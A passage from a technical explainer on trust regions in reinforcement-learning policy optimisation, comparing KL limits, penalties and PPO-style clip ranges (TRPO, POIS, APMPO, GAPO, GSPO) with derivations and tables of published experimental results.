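| 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1/4 | 0.188 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1/8 | 0.109 | 0.875 | 0.14 | 4.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1/100 | 0.0099 | 0.99 | 0.010 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ |

The KL values are all tiny, but their order matters here. The bound's recommended update gets smaller as the variance decreases down the table. A rule that narrowed the trust region whenever rewards varied more would instead allow larger updates as the variance decreased.

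A_max can also change while the variance barely changes. Suppose the advantages in every state have a standard deviation of 1 and a maximum of 3, and one additional action has an advantage of 100 but a probability of one in a million. That action adds only 0.01 to the variance, but it cuts the recommended KL by a factor of about 1,100. The batch will almost certainly not contain it. An algorithm can estimate Var(A) from its data but not A_max, so it can't compute the recommended KL even with the right formula.

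States usually differ in how much their advantages vary. The penalty in the theorem depends only on the largest KL divergence in any state, so once the policy has changed by some amount in one state, it can change as much in the others without increasing the penalty. The best update therefore has the same KL in every state where actions differ in advantage, and Var(A) in the formula becomes the square of the average standard deviation across visited states. If the policy either always or never succeeds in nine out of ten visited states, the average standard deviation is a tenth of that in the remaining states, and the recommended KL is a hundredth of what it would be if every state were like those remaining ones.

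### What a fixed KL limit implies

TRPO reverses the calculation. It fixes the KL divergence at δ, which determines the price:

λ = sd(A) / √(2δ),

where sd(A) is the standard deviation of the advantages. The probability ratio of an action is then about

1 + √(2δ) × A/sd(A).

The last factor is the standardised advantage. A KL limit therefore implicitly standardises advantages, as GRPO does explicitly by dividing by the group's standard deviation. With δ = 0.01, √(2δ) is 0.141. If two of eight responses are correct, the standardised advantages are +1.73 for the correct responses and −0.58 for the wrong ones, so the target ratios are about 1.24 and 0.92.

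Suppose sd(A) falls to a tenth of its earlier value while A_max stays the same, perhaps because the policy now handles most states well. The KL allowed by the bound would fall to a hundredth of its earlier value. TRPO's fixed KL limit would keep the step the same size, but the gain from it would be a tenth as large.

TRPO limits the average KL over a batch, so all states in the batch share one λ, and each state's KL is proportional to the variance of its advantages. The policy therefore changes most in states where the choice of action matters most. Standardising rewards within each group instead gives every prompt its own λ. In the idealised problem, the policy then changes as much on prompts where it nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails as on other prompts. The theorem favours equal KL in every state only because it penalises the maximum KL over states. Achiam's bound penalises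 the average, so it gives no reason to equalise KL across states.

### How estimation error shortens the best step

All of this assumes exact advantages. In Achiam's version of the bound, errors in them add a cost proportional to the size of the step. A simple model of an update of length x in a given direction is

guaranteed gain = gx − cx² − kσx/√N.

Here g is the estimated gain per unit of movement and c is the curvature, which stands for the penalty on policy change. The last term allows for error. N is the number of independent samples, σ is the standard deviation of a single sample's estimate of the gain per unit of movement, and k is the number of standard errors to guard against. The best step is

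x = (g − kσ/√N) / (2c),

or zero if that is negative.

The table uses σ = 10g and k = 2. The last two columns compare the step and the guaranteed gain with their values for unlimited data.

| Samples | Allowance for error, as a share of g | Best step | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 1,600 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 6,400 | 25% | 75% | 56% |
| 40,000 | 10% | 90% | 81% |

With 400 samples, no step is guaranteed a gain, and only more or better data can change that. Multiplying all rewards by ten multiplies g, c and σ by ten and leaves the step unchanged, so the noise matters only relative to the gain.

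A fixed clip range makes no such adjustment. Liu analyses an action whose estimated advantage is positive in some samples and negative in others. Moving the ratio beyond the clip range then lowers the average objective, so noise helps keep the policy inside the range. Within the range, the best ratio is still at the upper edge whenever the average advantage is positive, however small. With ε = 0.2, an action with an average advantage of 0.01 and an error of 1 has the same optimum, 1.2, as an action whose advantage is known to be 1. PPO takes too few gradient steps per batch to reach that optimum for every action, so the weaker gradient from a small average advantage still makes some difference.

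### Earlier bounds that include sampling error

Two years before TRPO, Pirotta, Restelli and Bascetta, in *Adaptive Step–Size for Policy Gradient Methods*, derived a guarantee with the same structure as the model above. It applies to policies that draw a continuous action from a normal distribution with a fixed spread. For an update along the policy gradient, the lower bound on improvement is a quadratic function of the step size, so the step size that maximizes it has an explicit formula. At that step size, the guaranteed gain is half the gain predicted from the gradient alone.

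When the gradient is estimated, both parts of the bound allow for error. The gain uses the absolute value of each component minus its possible error, or zero if the error is larger. The penalty uses the absolute value plus the error. Suppose a policy has two parameters, with estimated gradient components of 3 and 1 and a possible error of 1 in each. The gain then uses 2 and 0, and the penalty uses 4 and 2. The recommended step size is proportional to the sum of the squares in the gain divided by the square of the sum in the penalty, so allowing for error reduces it from 10/16 to 4/36 of the same constant, a cut of 82%. If the errors exceed every component, the step is zero. Halving the possible error takes four times as many runs.

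Metelli, Faccio and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling*, focus on the error that comes from weighting old data by probability ratios. They point out that TRPO's KL term comes from a bound on exact quantities and so doesn't account for this uncertainty. Their algorithm, POIS, maximises a lower limit on the new policy's return. With probability at least 1 − q, the return is no lower than

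estimated return − R_max × √((1 − q)/q × D/N),

where R_max is the largest absolute return, N is the number of runs and D is the average squared probability ratio of a whole run. D is 1 if the policy hasn't changed, and N/D is the effective sample size. For 90% confidence the penalty is 3R_max√(D/N), so making it half as large takes four times the data.

D grows quickly in long tasks because the ratio of a run is the product of the ratios of its actions. If every action's ratio is 0.8 or 1.2 with equal probability, its average square is 1.04, so over 1,000 actions D is 1.04¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁷. No practical batch is large enough to compensate for that. If the ratios are 0.99 and 1.01, D is only about 1.11. TRPO and PPO avoid this growth by weighting each action by its own ratio, and accept the surrogate's bias in exchange for much less noise.

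POIS bounds the return itself, whereas the simple model bounds the change in return. The POIS penalty is therefore positive even at the old policy, and near there it grows only with the square of the step. POIS therefore takes shorter steps when it has less data, but its step is zero only if the estimated gradient is zero. *Truncating Trajectories in Monte Carlo Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes this as an adaptive trust region defined by confidence intervals. It proposes narrowing the intervals by cutting some runs short, which makes better use of the collected data and brings the estimate closer to the true return.

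Queeney and colleagues added sampling error to TRPO's own bound. Their extra penalty is proportional to

R × √(variance of the gradient estimate along the step),

where R² is roughly the number of parameters divided by the number of samples. For 5,000 parameters, 1,000 independent samples and 95% confidence, R² is about 5.3. The penalty depends on direction, so a step of the same length costs more along directions in which individual samples disagree. Their algorithm, uncertainty-aware TRPO, turns this into a trust region by adding a multiple of R² times the gradient's covariance matrix to the Fisher matrix F.

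The multiplier, 0.0006, was chosen so that the average KL between successive policies matched TRPO's. The experiments therefore test whether redirecting updates away from noisy directions helps, but not whether noisy batches need shorter steps overall. The right multiplier also depends on the units of reward. Multiplying all rewards by ten leaves F unchanged but makes the covariance a hundred times larger, so a fixed multiplier is only appropriate if the rewards have a standard scale.

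Queeney and colleagues compared TRPO with uncertainty-aware TRPO on four simulated walking and swimming tasks, using 50 random seeds and 1,000 time steps of data per update. Earlier implementations of TRPO typically used 5,000 to 50,000 time steps. The two algorithms' average performance was statistically indistinguishable on three tasks, and uncertainty-aware TRPO did better on the fourth, Hopper. On Hopper, the average score of TRPO's worst 20% of runs fell over the course of training. The researchers then added errors to the gradient that worked against the estimate, each as large as one standard error. With these errors, uncertainty-aware TRPO scored 98% higher than TRPO on one task and 66% higher on another.

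The comparison also showed that TRPO's main calculation often proposed updates that exceeded its nominal KL limit of 0.01. Almost 40% of all proposed updates had at least twice the intended KL divergence, and almost 20% had at least three times as much. TRPO estimates F from the same small batch, so its estimate of how far the policy will move is unreliable in directions that the batch barely covers. Its final check shortens the steps that exceed the limit.

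### Should the clip range be inversely proportional to reward variability?

Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Adapt to Thrive! Adaptive Power-Mean Policy Optimization for Improved LLM Reasoning*, argue that it should. Their method, APMPO, sets the upper clip range for each update from the mean μ and standard deviation σ_R of the rewards:

upper range = minimum + (maximum − minimum) × tanh(μ/σ_R),

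where tanh rises smoothly from 0 towards 1 as μ/σ_R grows. The lower range stays fixed. The reasoning is that steady rewards give a clear direction for improvement, while fluctuating ones call for caution.

To support the rule, they split the surrogate's error into two parts. The first is the usual penalty for policy change, β × KL. The second is α × σ_R, where σ_R now means the standard deviation of the error in the estimated rewards and α is the square root of the average squared probability ratio. They subtract both parts from the surrogate gain, so a larger σ_R leaves a smaller total. They argue that the KL term must then shrink to keep the total positive, and conclude that the best clip range is proportional to 1/σ_R.

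The conclusion doesn't follow, because α is a constant in the argument. The noise term is then the same for every clip range, so it lowers the guaranteed gain without changing which range is best. The argument also leaves out that narrowing the range reduces the surrogate gain. Suppose a range of ε brings a gain of ε and a penalty of ε², in convenient units. The best range is 0.5 at any noise level. If the noise term is 0.16, the guaranteed gain is positive for ranges between 0.2 and 0.8. If the noise term rises to 0.24, the guaranteed gain is positive only between 0.4 and 0.6, so the smallest range that guarantees an improvement has risen with the noise. If the noise term is above 0.25, no range guarantees an improvement.

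α depends weakly on the clip range. If the ratios are 0.8 and 1.2, α is 1.02, compared with 1 for no update. Including this dependence makes the best range shrink slightly as noise increases, but the range becomes nearly proportional to 1/σ_R only if the noise is large compared with the curvature from the policy-change penalty. That penalty is very large in the improvement bound.

A better derivation would include only the error in the estimated change, since errors that affect the old and new policies equally don't influence the choice between them. The relevant quantity is the average of (r − 1) times the error, which is at most about ε × σ_R. The loss from noise is then proportional to the step size, as in the simple model, and the best clip range falls linearly to zero as noise increases. Theory therefore supports Huang and colleagues' intuition that unreliable rewards call for smaller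 updates, although it gives a different formula.

A more serious difficulty is that σ_R measures errors in the proof but the spread of the rewards themselves in the algorithm. With an exact checker that awards 0 or 1, the rewards contain no errors, and σ_R depends only on the success rate. The ratio μ/σ_R is then the square root of the odds of success, so APMPO widens its upper range as the success rate rises. Two correct responses out of eight and six out of eight have the same standard deviation, 0.433, but the upper range goes 52% of the way from its minimum to its maximum in the first case and 94% in the second.

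The rule also depends on which numbers are used as rewards. Giving correct and wrong answers +1 and −1 produces the same standardised advantages as giving them 1 and 0. But at a success rate of one half, the mean reward is zero with +1 and −1, so the clip range drops to its minimum instead of going 76% of the way to its maximum. A rule derived from the improvement bound couldn't behave like this, because the bound depends on advantages, and changing the reward numbers in this way only changes their scale.

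### Should the clip range grow with the advantage?

Jia and colleagues start from the exponential-weight solution and reach nearly the opposite rule. In that solution, the best probability ratio is about 1 + A/λ. They argue that their method, GAPO, should clip at this ratio, which makes the upper range proportional to the advantage. They don't divide advantages by the standard deviation, so a correct response has an advantage of 1 minus the group's success rate. The only correct response in a group of eight therefore has an advantage of 0.875, and its upper range should be seven times that of a correct response in a group with seven successes, where the advantage is 0.125.

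Chen and colleagues had made a related argument for PPO. A large advantage produces a large gradient, so the probability ratio reaches the edge of the clip range after few gradient steps. The remaining steps on the same batch then mostly update actions that matter less. Their method also uses the exponential-weight solution as a target and controls it with a single parameter, λ.

The proportional rule requires λ to be the same for every prompt. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their derivation is exact only for a batch with one prompt and that they treat λ as a global constant. A constant λ is justified within a batch, because a limit on the batch's average KL implies one λ for all its prompts, but the limit doesn't imply the same λ for every batch. With a fixed KL limit, λ is proportional to the standard deviation of the advantages, so a batch in which most prompts have nearly uniform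 rewards would have a lower λ and wider ranges for all its prompts.

Giving each prompt its own λ would make the pattern stronger. The table compares the approximate target ratios for a correct response when all prompts share a λ of 3.54 and when each prompt's λ is set to give a KL of 0.01. The ratios match when half the responses are correct.

| Correct responses out of 8 | Advantage | Target ratio with one λ | Target ratio with equal KL |
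|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 | 1.25 | 1.37 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.21 | 1.24 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 1.07 | 1.08 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 1.04 | 1.05 |

In both columns, the ratio should rise as success becomes rarer, so the shared λ affects the size of the adjustment but not its direction.

The step from this result to GAPO's clip range is weaker. The derivation concerns the probability of a whole response, but GAPO's main version clips the geometric mean of the token ratios. For a response of 1,000 tokens, a geometric mean of 1.005 means that the whole response has become about 147 times as likely. If the best ratio for a response of T tokens is exp(A/λ), the best geometric mean is exp(A/(λT)), so the clip range should be narrower for longer responses. GAPO's formula has no term for length. Jia and colleagues also infer from clip ranges of around 0.001 that λ is around 1,000. But if the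 1,000-token response above has an advantage of 0.875, its whole-response ratio of about 147 corresponds to a λ of about 0.18.

GAPO increases the upper clip range linearly from a minimum, used when all responses are correct, to a maximum, used when only one is, so the range isn't proportional to the advantage either. With the settings for one of the models, 0.003 and 0.005, a lone correct response gets about 1.5 times the range of a correct response in a group with seven successes, whereas the derivation implies it should get seven times the range. The lower range stays fixed, although the same derivation implies that it should widen as wrong answers become rarer. Jia and colleagues leave this for future work because, they argue, the lower range doesn't affect the correct responses they want to reinforce.

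The theory therefore supports the direction of GAPO's adjustment, for exact advantages, and says little about the numbers.

### When reward variance is signal

APMPO and GAPO can respond to the same group in opposite ways. The table shows where each method's upper clip range falls between that method's minimum and maximum when rewards are 0 or 1.

| Correct responses out of 8 | Standard deviation of rewards | APMPO | GAPO |
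|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.331 | 36% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.433 | 52% | 86% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 76% | 57% |
| 6 | 0.433 | 94% | 29% |
| 7 | 0.331 | 99% | 14% |

Neither column follows the standard deviation, which peaks in the middle. GAPO treats a rare success as valuable information about a hard problem, while APMPO treats it as a possible fluke.

If the checker is exact, GAPO's assumption is the better one, because even a small group gives a fair estimate of a rare success's advantage. With one correct response out of eight, a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 0.3% to 53%, so the correct response's advantage is between 0.47 and almost 1. With four out of eight, the range is 0.16 to 0.84. With only one correct response, though, the group doesn't show which of its tokens made it correct. The update reinforces everything in that response, including any irrelevant habits, whereas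 several correct responses reinforce what they have in common.

Giving rare successes the widest clip range is riskier if the checker sometimes accepts wrong answers, or if responses can reach the right answer by luck. Suppose the checker accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. When the policy is right half the time, 95% of the accepted responses are right. When it is right only 2% of the time, 29% are, so the widest clip range would mostly reinforce mistakes.

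The rewards alone don't show which situation applies. A pass rate of 25% could come from an exact checker and a policy that is right 25% of the time, or from a checker that passes one wrong answer in six and a policy that is right 10% of the time. The rewards have the same mean and standard deviation in both cases. With the exact checker, a passing response is worth 0.75 more than the policy's average. With the faulty one, only 40% of passing responses are right, so a passing response is worth only 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 more than the average. An adaptive rule that uses only the mean and standard deviation would set the same limit for both.

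Low reward variance can also slow training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) studies how long policy-gradient training takes to raise the true reward by a given amount when it optimises the scores of a reward model, a network trained to imitate human judgements. It proves that if the initial policy's responses all get similar scores, both the scores and the true reward rise slowly, because the objective is nearly flat. This can happen even when the reward model is accurate. For example, a model that scored three responses 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 could rank them perfectly and still produce a very small gradient. The variance also depends on the policy, so the same reward model can work well for training one policy and poorly for another.

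In the exponential-weight solution, the effect of the advantages' spread on the expected gain depends on whether λ or the KL is fixed. With a fixed λ, the gain is Var(A)/λ, so cutting the standard deviation to a tenth cuts the gain to a hundredth. With a fixed KL limit δ, the gain is √(2δ) × sd(A), which falls only to a tenth. Standardising the advantages or fixing the KL therefore speeds up learning when the scores are close together but accurate. If the scores contain errors of a constant size, though, those errors make up more of the spread as the real differences shrink, so the algorithm moves just as far in an increasingly noisy direction.

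An algorithm needs more than the spread of the rewards to separate the two. Queeney and colleagues' covariance matrix captures sampling error by measuring how much the gradient estimates vary across individual samples. It would miss a checker that consistently accepts the same kind of wrong answer, because the estimates would then consistently point in the wrong direction. Detecting that error takes a second, independent judgement of the same responses.

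## Controlled experiments with fixed clip ranges and KL limits

The improvement bound permits only tiny updates, so engineers choose the limit by experiment. On simulated robots, a constant KL limit has worked better than a constant penalty, and a clip range of 0.2 does reasonably well on most tasks. The best value varies with the task and with other settings, especially the learning rate. Few of these experiments changed the limit partway through a run.

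### A constant KL limit against a constant penalty

In the TRPO paper, Schulman and colleagues compared TRPO with the natural policy gradient on four tasks: swimming, hopping, walking and balancing a pole on a cart. Both methods compute the same update direction. TRPO scales the step to a KL divergence of 0.01, while the natural policy gradient multiplies the direction by a constant 1/λ, which amounts to penalizing KL with a fixed coefficient λ. For the natural policy gradient, they tried step sizes a factor of three apart and kept the one with the best final performance.

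TRPO solved all four tasks. The fixed penalty did well on the two easier ones but never produced a hopping or walking gait that moved forward.

With a fixed λ, the KL divergence of a step grows with the square of the gradient. A λ that keeps steps safe when the gradient is large therefore makes them very small when the gradient is small. The result fits the argument that a penalty has to change during training. The grid was coarse, though, since a factor of three in step size is a factor of nine in KL. Because every TRPO run used a KL limit of 0.01, the experiment also can't show whether another limit would have been better or whether the best limit changed as the robots learned.

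### Clip ranges and penalties in the PPO paper

Schulman and colleagues tested more settings when they introduced PPO. They trained on seven simulated-robot tasks for a million time steps each, with three random seeds per task. They scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result on each task gets 1.

| Limit on the update | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | −0.39 |
| Clip range 0.1 | 0.76 |
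| Clip range 0.2 | 0.82 |
| Clip range 0.3 | 0.70 |
| Adaptive penalty, KL target 0.003 | 0.68 |
| Adaptive penalty, KL target 0.01 | 0.74 |
| Adaptive penalty, KL target 0.03 | 0.71 |
| Fixed penalty, λ = 0.3 | 0.62 |
| Fixed penalty, λ = 1 | 0.71 |
| Fixed penalty, λ = 3 | 0.72 |
| Fixed penalty, λ = 10 | 0.69 |

The adaptive penalty adjusts λ after each update. The algorithm halves λ if the measured KL is below the target divided by 1.5, and doubles it if the KL is above 1.5 times the target. With a target of 0.01, λ stays the same if the KL is between 0.0067 and 0.015.

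This rule could overshoot. If the optimiser fully maximised the penalised objective, KL would be proportional to 1/λ², so doubling λ would cut KL to a quarter. A KL of 0.02 would drop to 0.005, which is low enough for the algorithm to halve λ again. PPO takes a limited number of gradient steps, which probably weakens the response. Schulman and colleagues found that KL rarely missed its target by much and that the starting value of λ hardly mattered. The rule adapts λ but keeps the KL target the same throughout training, so it is another way of enforcing a fixed trust region.

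Training without any limit scored below zero because one task, HalfCheetah, ended up far worse than a random policy. Among the clip ranges, 0.2 was best, but the gaps are modest for three seeds per task, and an average over seven tasks can't show whether the best range differed between tasks.

The three KL targets correspond to clip ranges of about 0.08, 0.14 and 0.24. All three scored lower than clipping with ranges of 0.1 and 0.2, so the size of the trust region probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the methods.

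The fixed penalties did better than the TRPO experiment would suggest. The average score varied by at most 0.10 as λ rose from 0.3 to 10. One likely reason is that PPO takes many small gradient steps, so the learning rate and the number of steps also limit how far the policy moves, whereas the natural policy gradient takes one step whose length depends directly on λ.

Colletti and Holzinger (2026), in *KLip-PPO*, repeated the comparison with current code. They swept three clip ranges (0.1 to 0.3), five fixed penalties λ (0.1 to 10) and five KL targets (0.003 to 0.1) on CartPole, HalfCheetah and Hopper. They then used a clip range of 0.2, a λ of 1 and a KL target of 0.02 on all seven tasks, with five seeds each. The table shows the average final returns and their standard deviations.

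| Task | Clip range 0.2 | Fixed λ = 1 | KL target 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 478 ± 18 | 484 ± 23 | 492 ± 9 |
| LunarLander | 107 ± 8 | 121 ± 12 | 125 ± 20 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,955 ± 312 | 2,111 ± 1,066 | 2,207 ± 1,117 |
| Hopper | 2,598 ± 278 | 2,616 ± 208 | 2,236 ± 365 |
| Walker2d | 3,717 ± 425 | 3,995 ± 402 | 3,639 ± 374 |
| Ant | 2,193 ± 361 | 16 ± 16 | 159 ± 86 |
| Humanoid | 660 ± 70 | 342 ± 31 | 553 ± 22 |

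On the first five tasks, the methods performed similarly. On Ant, both penalties failed almost completely, and on Humanoid they did worse than clipping. Colletti and Holzinger attribute this to using the same λ for every sample: if λ is high enough to restrain the few samples with extreme ratios, it restrains the others too much, whereas clipping acts on each sample separately. They prove that PPO's clipped objective has the same gradient as a penalty with a separate coefficient for each sample, chosen to cancel the gradient wherever clipping would remove it. As expected, the two versions gave identical returns in their runs.

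The experiment doesn't establish that explanation, though it is plausible. The sweep left out Ant and Humanoid, the two tasks where the penalties failed. If the best λ or KL target differs on those tasks, the settings carried over from easier tasks could explain much of the gap. The clip range came from the same sweep, so the comparison shows that 0.2 transfers better than λ = 1 or a KL target of 0.02.

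### How the best limit varies between tasks

The largest study of these settings is *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues, 2020). The researchers trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated-robot tasks, varying more than 50 design choices. When testing clip ranges, they also randomised the learning rate and the number of passes over each batch. They compared the ranges by their 95th percentile of performance, which is roughly what an engineer would get after tuning the other settings with about 20 trials.

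Andrychowicz and colleagues found that clip ranges of 0.2 and 0.3 did reasonably well on all five tasks, but 0.1 or 0.5 did better on some. They recommend starting at 0.25 and trying higher and lower values. They set the lower limit on the probability ratio to 1/(1 + ε) instead of 1 − ε, so a range of 0.5 allows ratios from 0.67 to 1.5. They scored each setting by its average return over all of training, which favours settings that learn quickly over those that reach a slightly higher final return.

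In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) tuned PPO and TRPO separately on three tasks. They also tuned a version of TRPO that borrows details from PPO's standard code, such as rescaled rewards. The table shows the limits their grid searches selected.

| Task | Clip range, PPO | KL limit, TRPO | KL limit, TRPO with PPO's code details |
|---|---|---|---|
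| Walker2d | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Humanoid | 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Hopper | 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.04 |

The clip range stayed the same while the KL limit varied by a factor of three. Every selected KL limit was at least four times the 0.01 in the original TRPO experiments. The order of the tasks differs between the columns, with Hopper having the highest limit in one and the lowest in the other. Some of this variation may come from noise in the search and some from code details, so it is weak evidence that each task has its own best limit.

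A clip range might not transfer between robots with different numbers of motors. An action consists of one command per motor, and its probability ratio is the product of the commands' ratios. In *Beyond Fixed Morphologies*, Gallien (2025) shows that the spread of the log ratio grows with the square root of the number of motors. Suppose an update shifts the average command to every motor by 0.05 standard deviations. About 2% of sampled actions would then have ratios outside 0.8 to 1.2 on Hopper, which has three motors, compared with about 33% on Humanoid, which has seventeen. Colletti and Holzinger found that clipping removed the gradient from more than half of the samples on Humanoid.

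Gallien suggests multiplying the clip range by the square root of the number of motors, which would raise it from 0.2 to 0.82 for Humanoid. This would keep the permitted change per motor roughly constant, but it would also allow about seventeen times the total KL. The improvement bound penalises the total change in the policy, so it doesn't support this scaling, which is meant to keep learning speed similar across robots.

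### Clipping and the learning rate

Engstrom and colleagues show that the PPO paper's result without clipping depends on the other settings. They removed the clip and searched again for the best learning rate and implementation details. The table shows average returns, each estimated from at least 80 trained agents.

| Task | PPO | PPO without clipping | PPO without the code details | TRPO | TRPO with the code details |
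|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 3,292 | 2,867 | 2,735 | 2,791 | 3,050 |
| Hopper | 2,513 | 2,371 | 2,142 | 2,043 | 2,466 |
| Humanoid | 806 | 831 | 674 | 586 | 1,030 |

Engstrom and colleagues found that PPO without clipping matched ordinary PPO on Humanoid, came close on Hopper and scored 13% lower on Walker2d. On all three tasks it beat a version that kept the clip but dropped the implementation details. They conclude that these details matter more than the choice between PPO and TRPO. The comparison somewhat favours the unclipped version, because they tuned its implementation details but left ordinary PPO's at their standard values.

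The policy learning rates selected by the search were 5 to 7.5 times lower for the unclipped version than for ordinary PPO, which helps explain how training can work without a clip. Smaller gradient steps keep the policy close to the old one even when the objective puts no limit on the ratio. The clip range and learning rate therefore partly substitute for each other, so a sweep of one finds the best value only for the fixed setting of the other. A narrow clip range that does badly at a high learning rate might do well at a lower one.

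### Tasks where clipping fails

Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020) argue in *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* that some of clipping's weaknesses don't show up on the standard benchmarks. They built small problems to expose these weaknesses.

In one problem, the policy chooses a number. Rewards peak near −0.9, and outside the interval from −1.0 to −0.8 they are only noise. PPO with a normal distribution over actions finds the peak within a few rounds and narrows the distribution around it. After about ten rounds, the distribution jumps away from the peak and doesn't return.

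The jump becomes more likely as the policy narrows during a run, even though the task and the rewards stay the same. If the standard deviation shrinks to a tenth of its value, the same shift in the mean produces 100 times the KL divergence. The gradient from an action two standard deviations from the mean also becomes ten times as large. With plain gradient ascent, the shift is then ten times as large too, so the KL divergence of the step grows by a factor of 10,000. Clipping can't stop a single oversized step, because it only removes the gradient once the ratio is out of range. A KL penalty doesn't prevent the jump either, but its gradient pulls the policy back during the remaining steps on the same batch.

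Another problem has 100 discrete actions. Half earn nothing, one earns 1 on average, and the rest earn about 0.5. PPO with clipping settled on a mediocre action in about half the runs, and 15% of runs still got stuck after the learning rate was cut to a hundredth of its original value. PPO with a KL penalty succeeded in all 20 runs.

Clipping lets the probability of any action with a positive advantage rise by the same factor per round. If the batch doesn't include the best action, the probabilities of the mediocre ones can each grow by up to 20%, and the best action becomes less likely to appear in the next batch. When the best action does appear, its probability can also rise by only 20%, even though its advantage at the start is about 0.75, against 0.25 for a mediocre action. In the exponential-weight solution from the previous section, a λ that raised a mediocre action's probability by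 a factor of 1.2 would raise the best one's by 1.2³, or about 1.73.

The penalty also often failed with 1,000 actions, finding the best one in only about 30% of runs, compared with less than 10% for clipping. A rule that limits the size of updates can't reinforce an action that the policy hasn't tried.

Hsu and colleagues found that whether clipping or a KL penalty performed better on standard robot tasks depended on the shape of the action distribution. With a beta distribution, which covers only a bounded interval, the KL penalty did as well as clipping or better on most tasks. This is further reason to doubt that the failures on Ant and Humanoid in *KLip-PPO* come from penalties in general.

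### Reward scale and normalisation

Most of these experiments provide little evidence about how the best limit depends on the scale of rewards, because PPO's usual code removes that scale. Sun and colleagues describe the standard procedure, which divides rewards by a running estimate of their standard deviation and then normalises the advantages in each batch.

*Muesli* (2021) tested the effect of advantage scale on two Atari games. It used a related algorithm that clips advantages, instead of probability ratios, before putting them into the exponential-weight formula. Performance fell quickly as the scale increased without clipping, but barely changed across scales from a thousandth to a thousand with clipping. This agrees with the theory that the effect of a fixed penalty coefficient depends on the units of the advantages, although it doesn't test PPO's own clip.

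Andrychowicz and colleagues found that normalising advantages made little difference on their five tasks. This is unsurprising, since neither clipping nor Adam depends much on the overall size of the advantages. Hsu and colleagues found that normalising advantages helped on some tasks and hurt on others. They also found that dividing rewards by a well-chosen constant worked as well as dividing by the running estimate.

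According to Hsu and colleagues, normalising advantages also gradually reduces the effective step size. With a KL penalty, dividing advantages by their standard deviation has the same effect as multiplying the penalty coefficient λ by that standard deviation, so the steps get shorter if the advantages spread out as the policy improves. *Muesli* also normalises advantages, so its updates don't shrink as the policy approaches the optimum, and it relies on a falling learning rate to make training settle.

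### Changing the limit during a run

A sweep of fixed limits can't show whether the limit should change during training. Suppose a run has two phases, with best clip ranges of 0.3 and 0.1, and each phase loses performance equal to the squared distance from its best range. In a sweep, 0.2 would do best, with a total loss of 0.02, compared with 0.04 for either 0.1 or 0.3. Switching from 0.3 to 0.1 between phases would lose nothing. If 0.2 were best in both phases, a schedule wouldn't help, but 0.2 would still beat 0.1 and 0.3 by the same margin of 0.02, so the sweep couldn't distinguish the two cases.

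Experiments with the learning rate offer indirect evidence. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that lowering the learning rate steadily to zero improved performance on four of five tasks, although only Ant improved much, by 15%. Engstrom and colleagues needed a falling learning rate to reach their best PPO results on Humanoid and Walker2d. Shorter steps late in training therefore seem to help. But a lower learning rate also averages out more of the gradient noise, so these gains don't show that the trust region should shrink.

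Engstrom and colleagues varied the KL limit during training in a version of TRPO that used PPO's implementation details. That version scored 1,030 on Humanoid, against 586 for ordinary TRPO. It also included several other changes, so the gain can't be attributed to the varying limit. A cleaner test would be to save the policy at several points in one run and continue training from each with several different limits.

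Easy tasks may not reveal a difference between methods. In *KLip-PPO*, all the methods came close to CartPole's maximum score of 500. In *Dual-Adaptive Z-Score PPO*, Taha (2026) found that a fixed range remained competitive on CartPole, while ranges that varied between samples did better on LunarLander and Acrobot.

### Clip ranges for language models

The robot policies in most of these experiments are small networks, often with two layers of 64 units. Language models sample from a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, most of them very unlikely at any given point, so the upper and lower clip limits have different effects.

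DAPO, a variant of GRPO, uses an upper clip range of 0.28 and a lower one of 0.2. The higher upper limit mainly affects unlikely tokens. A token with a probability of 0.9 can rise by at most 11%, so neither an upper limit of 0.2 nor one of 0.28 restricts it. A token with a probability of 0.01 can rise in one update to 0.012 with an upper limit of 0.2, or 0.0128 with 0.28, before its gradient disappears. If every update moved it to the limit, it would reach a probability of 0.5 in 22 updates with 0.2 and 16 with 0.28.

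Widening the lower range as well would let the policy discard tokens faster. Ten updates at a ratio of 0.8 leave a token with 11% of its original probability, and ten at 0.72 leave it with 4%. Sweeps that set both ranges to 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 change the two effects together, so their results can't be attributed to one or the other.

Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO) clips whole responses instead of tokens. It uses the geometric mean of a response's token ratios, which needs a much narrower clip range. If the log ratios of 1,000 tokens vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, their average has a standard deviation of 0.003. A clip range of 0.2 would almost never take effect, since a geometric mean of 1.2 would make a 1,000-token response about 10⁷⁹ times as likely. The ranges of 0.003 to 0.005 that Jia and colleagues used for GAPO are therefore not comparable with PPO's 0.2.

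As with GAPO, a fixed clip range permits larger changes to longer responses. If the per-token probability ratios have a geometric mean of 1.003, a 100-token response becomes 1.35 times as likely and a 10,000-token response about 10¹³ times as likely. A range tuned on short answers may not suit a model whose answers get longer during training.

Developers of recent large models use different kinds of clipping. According to Li and colleagues, Ling-2.6, Qwen-AgentWorld and Harvey Tenet clip whole responses with GSPO, while DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 clip individual tokens with GRPO. These models differ in too many other ways for their settings to count as a comparison. *Paper Index*, part of the documentation for Hugging Face's reinforcement-learning library TRL, reuses DeepSeek-R1's token-clipping range of 10 in its GRPO example.

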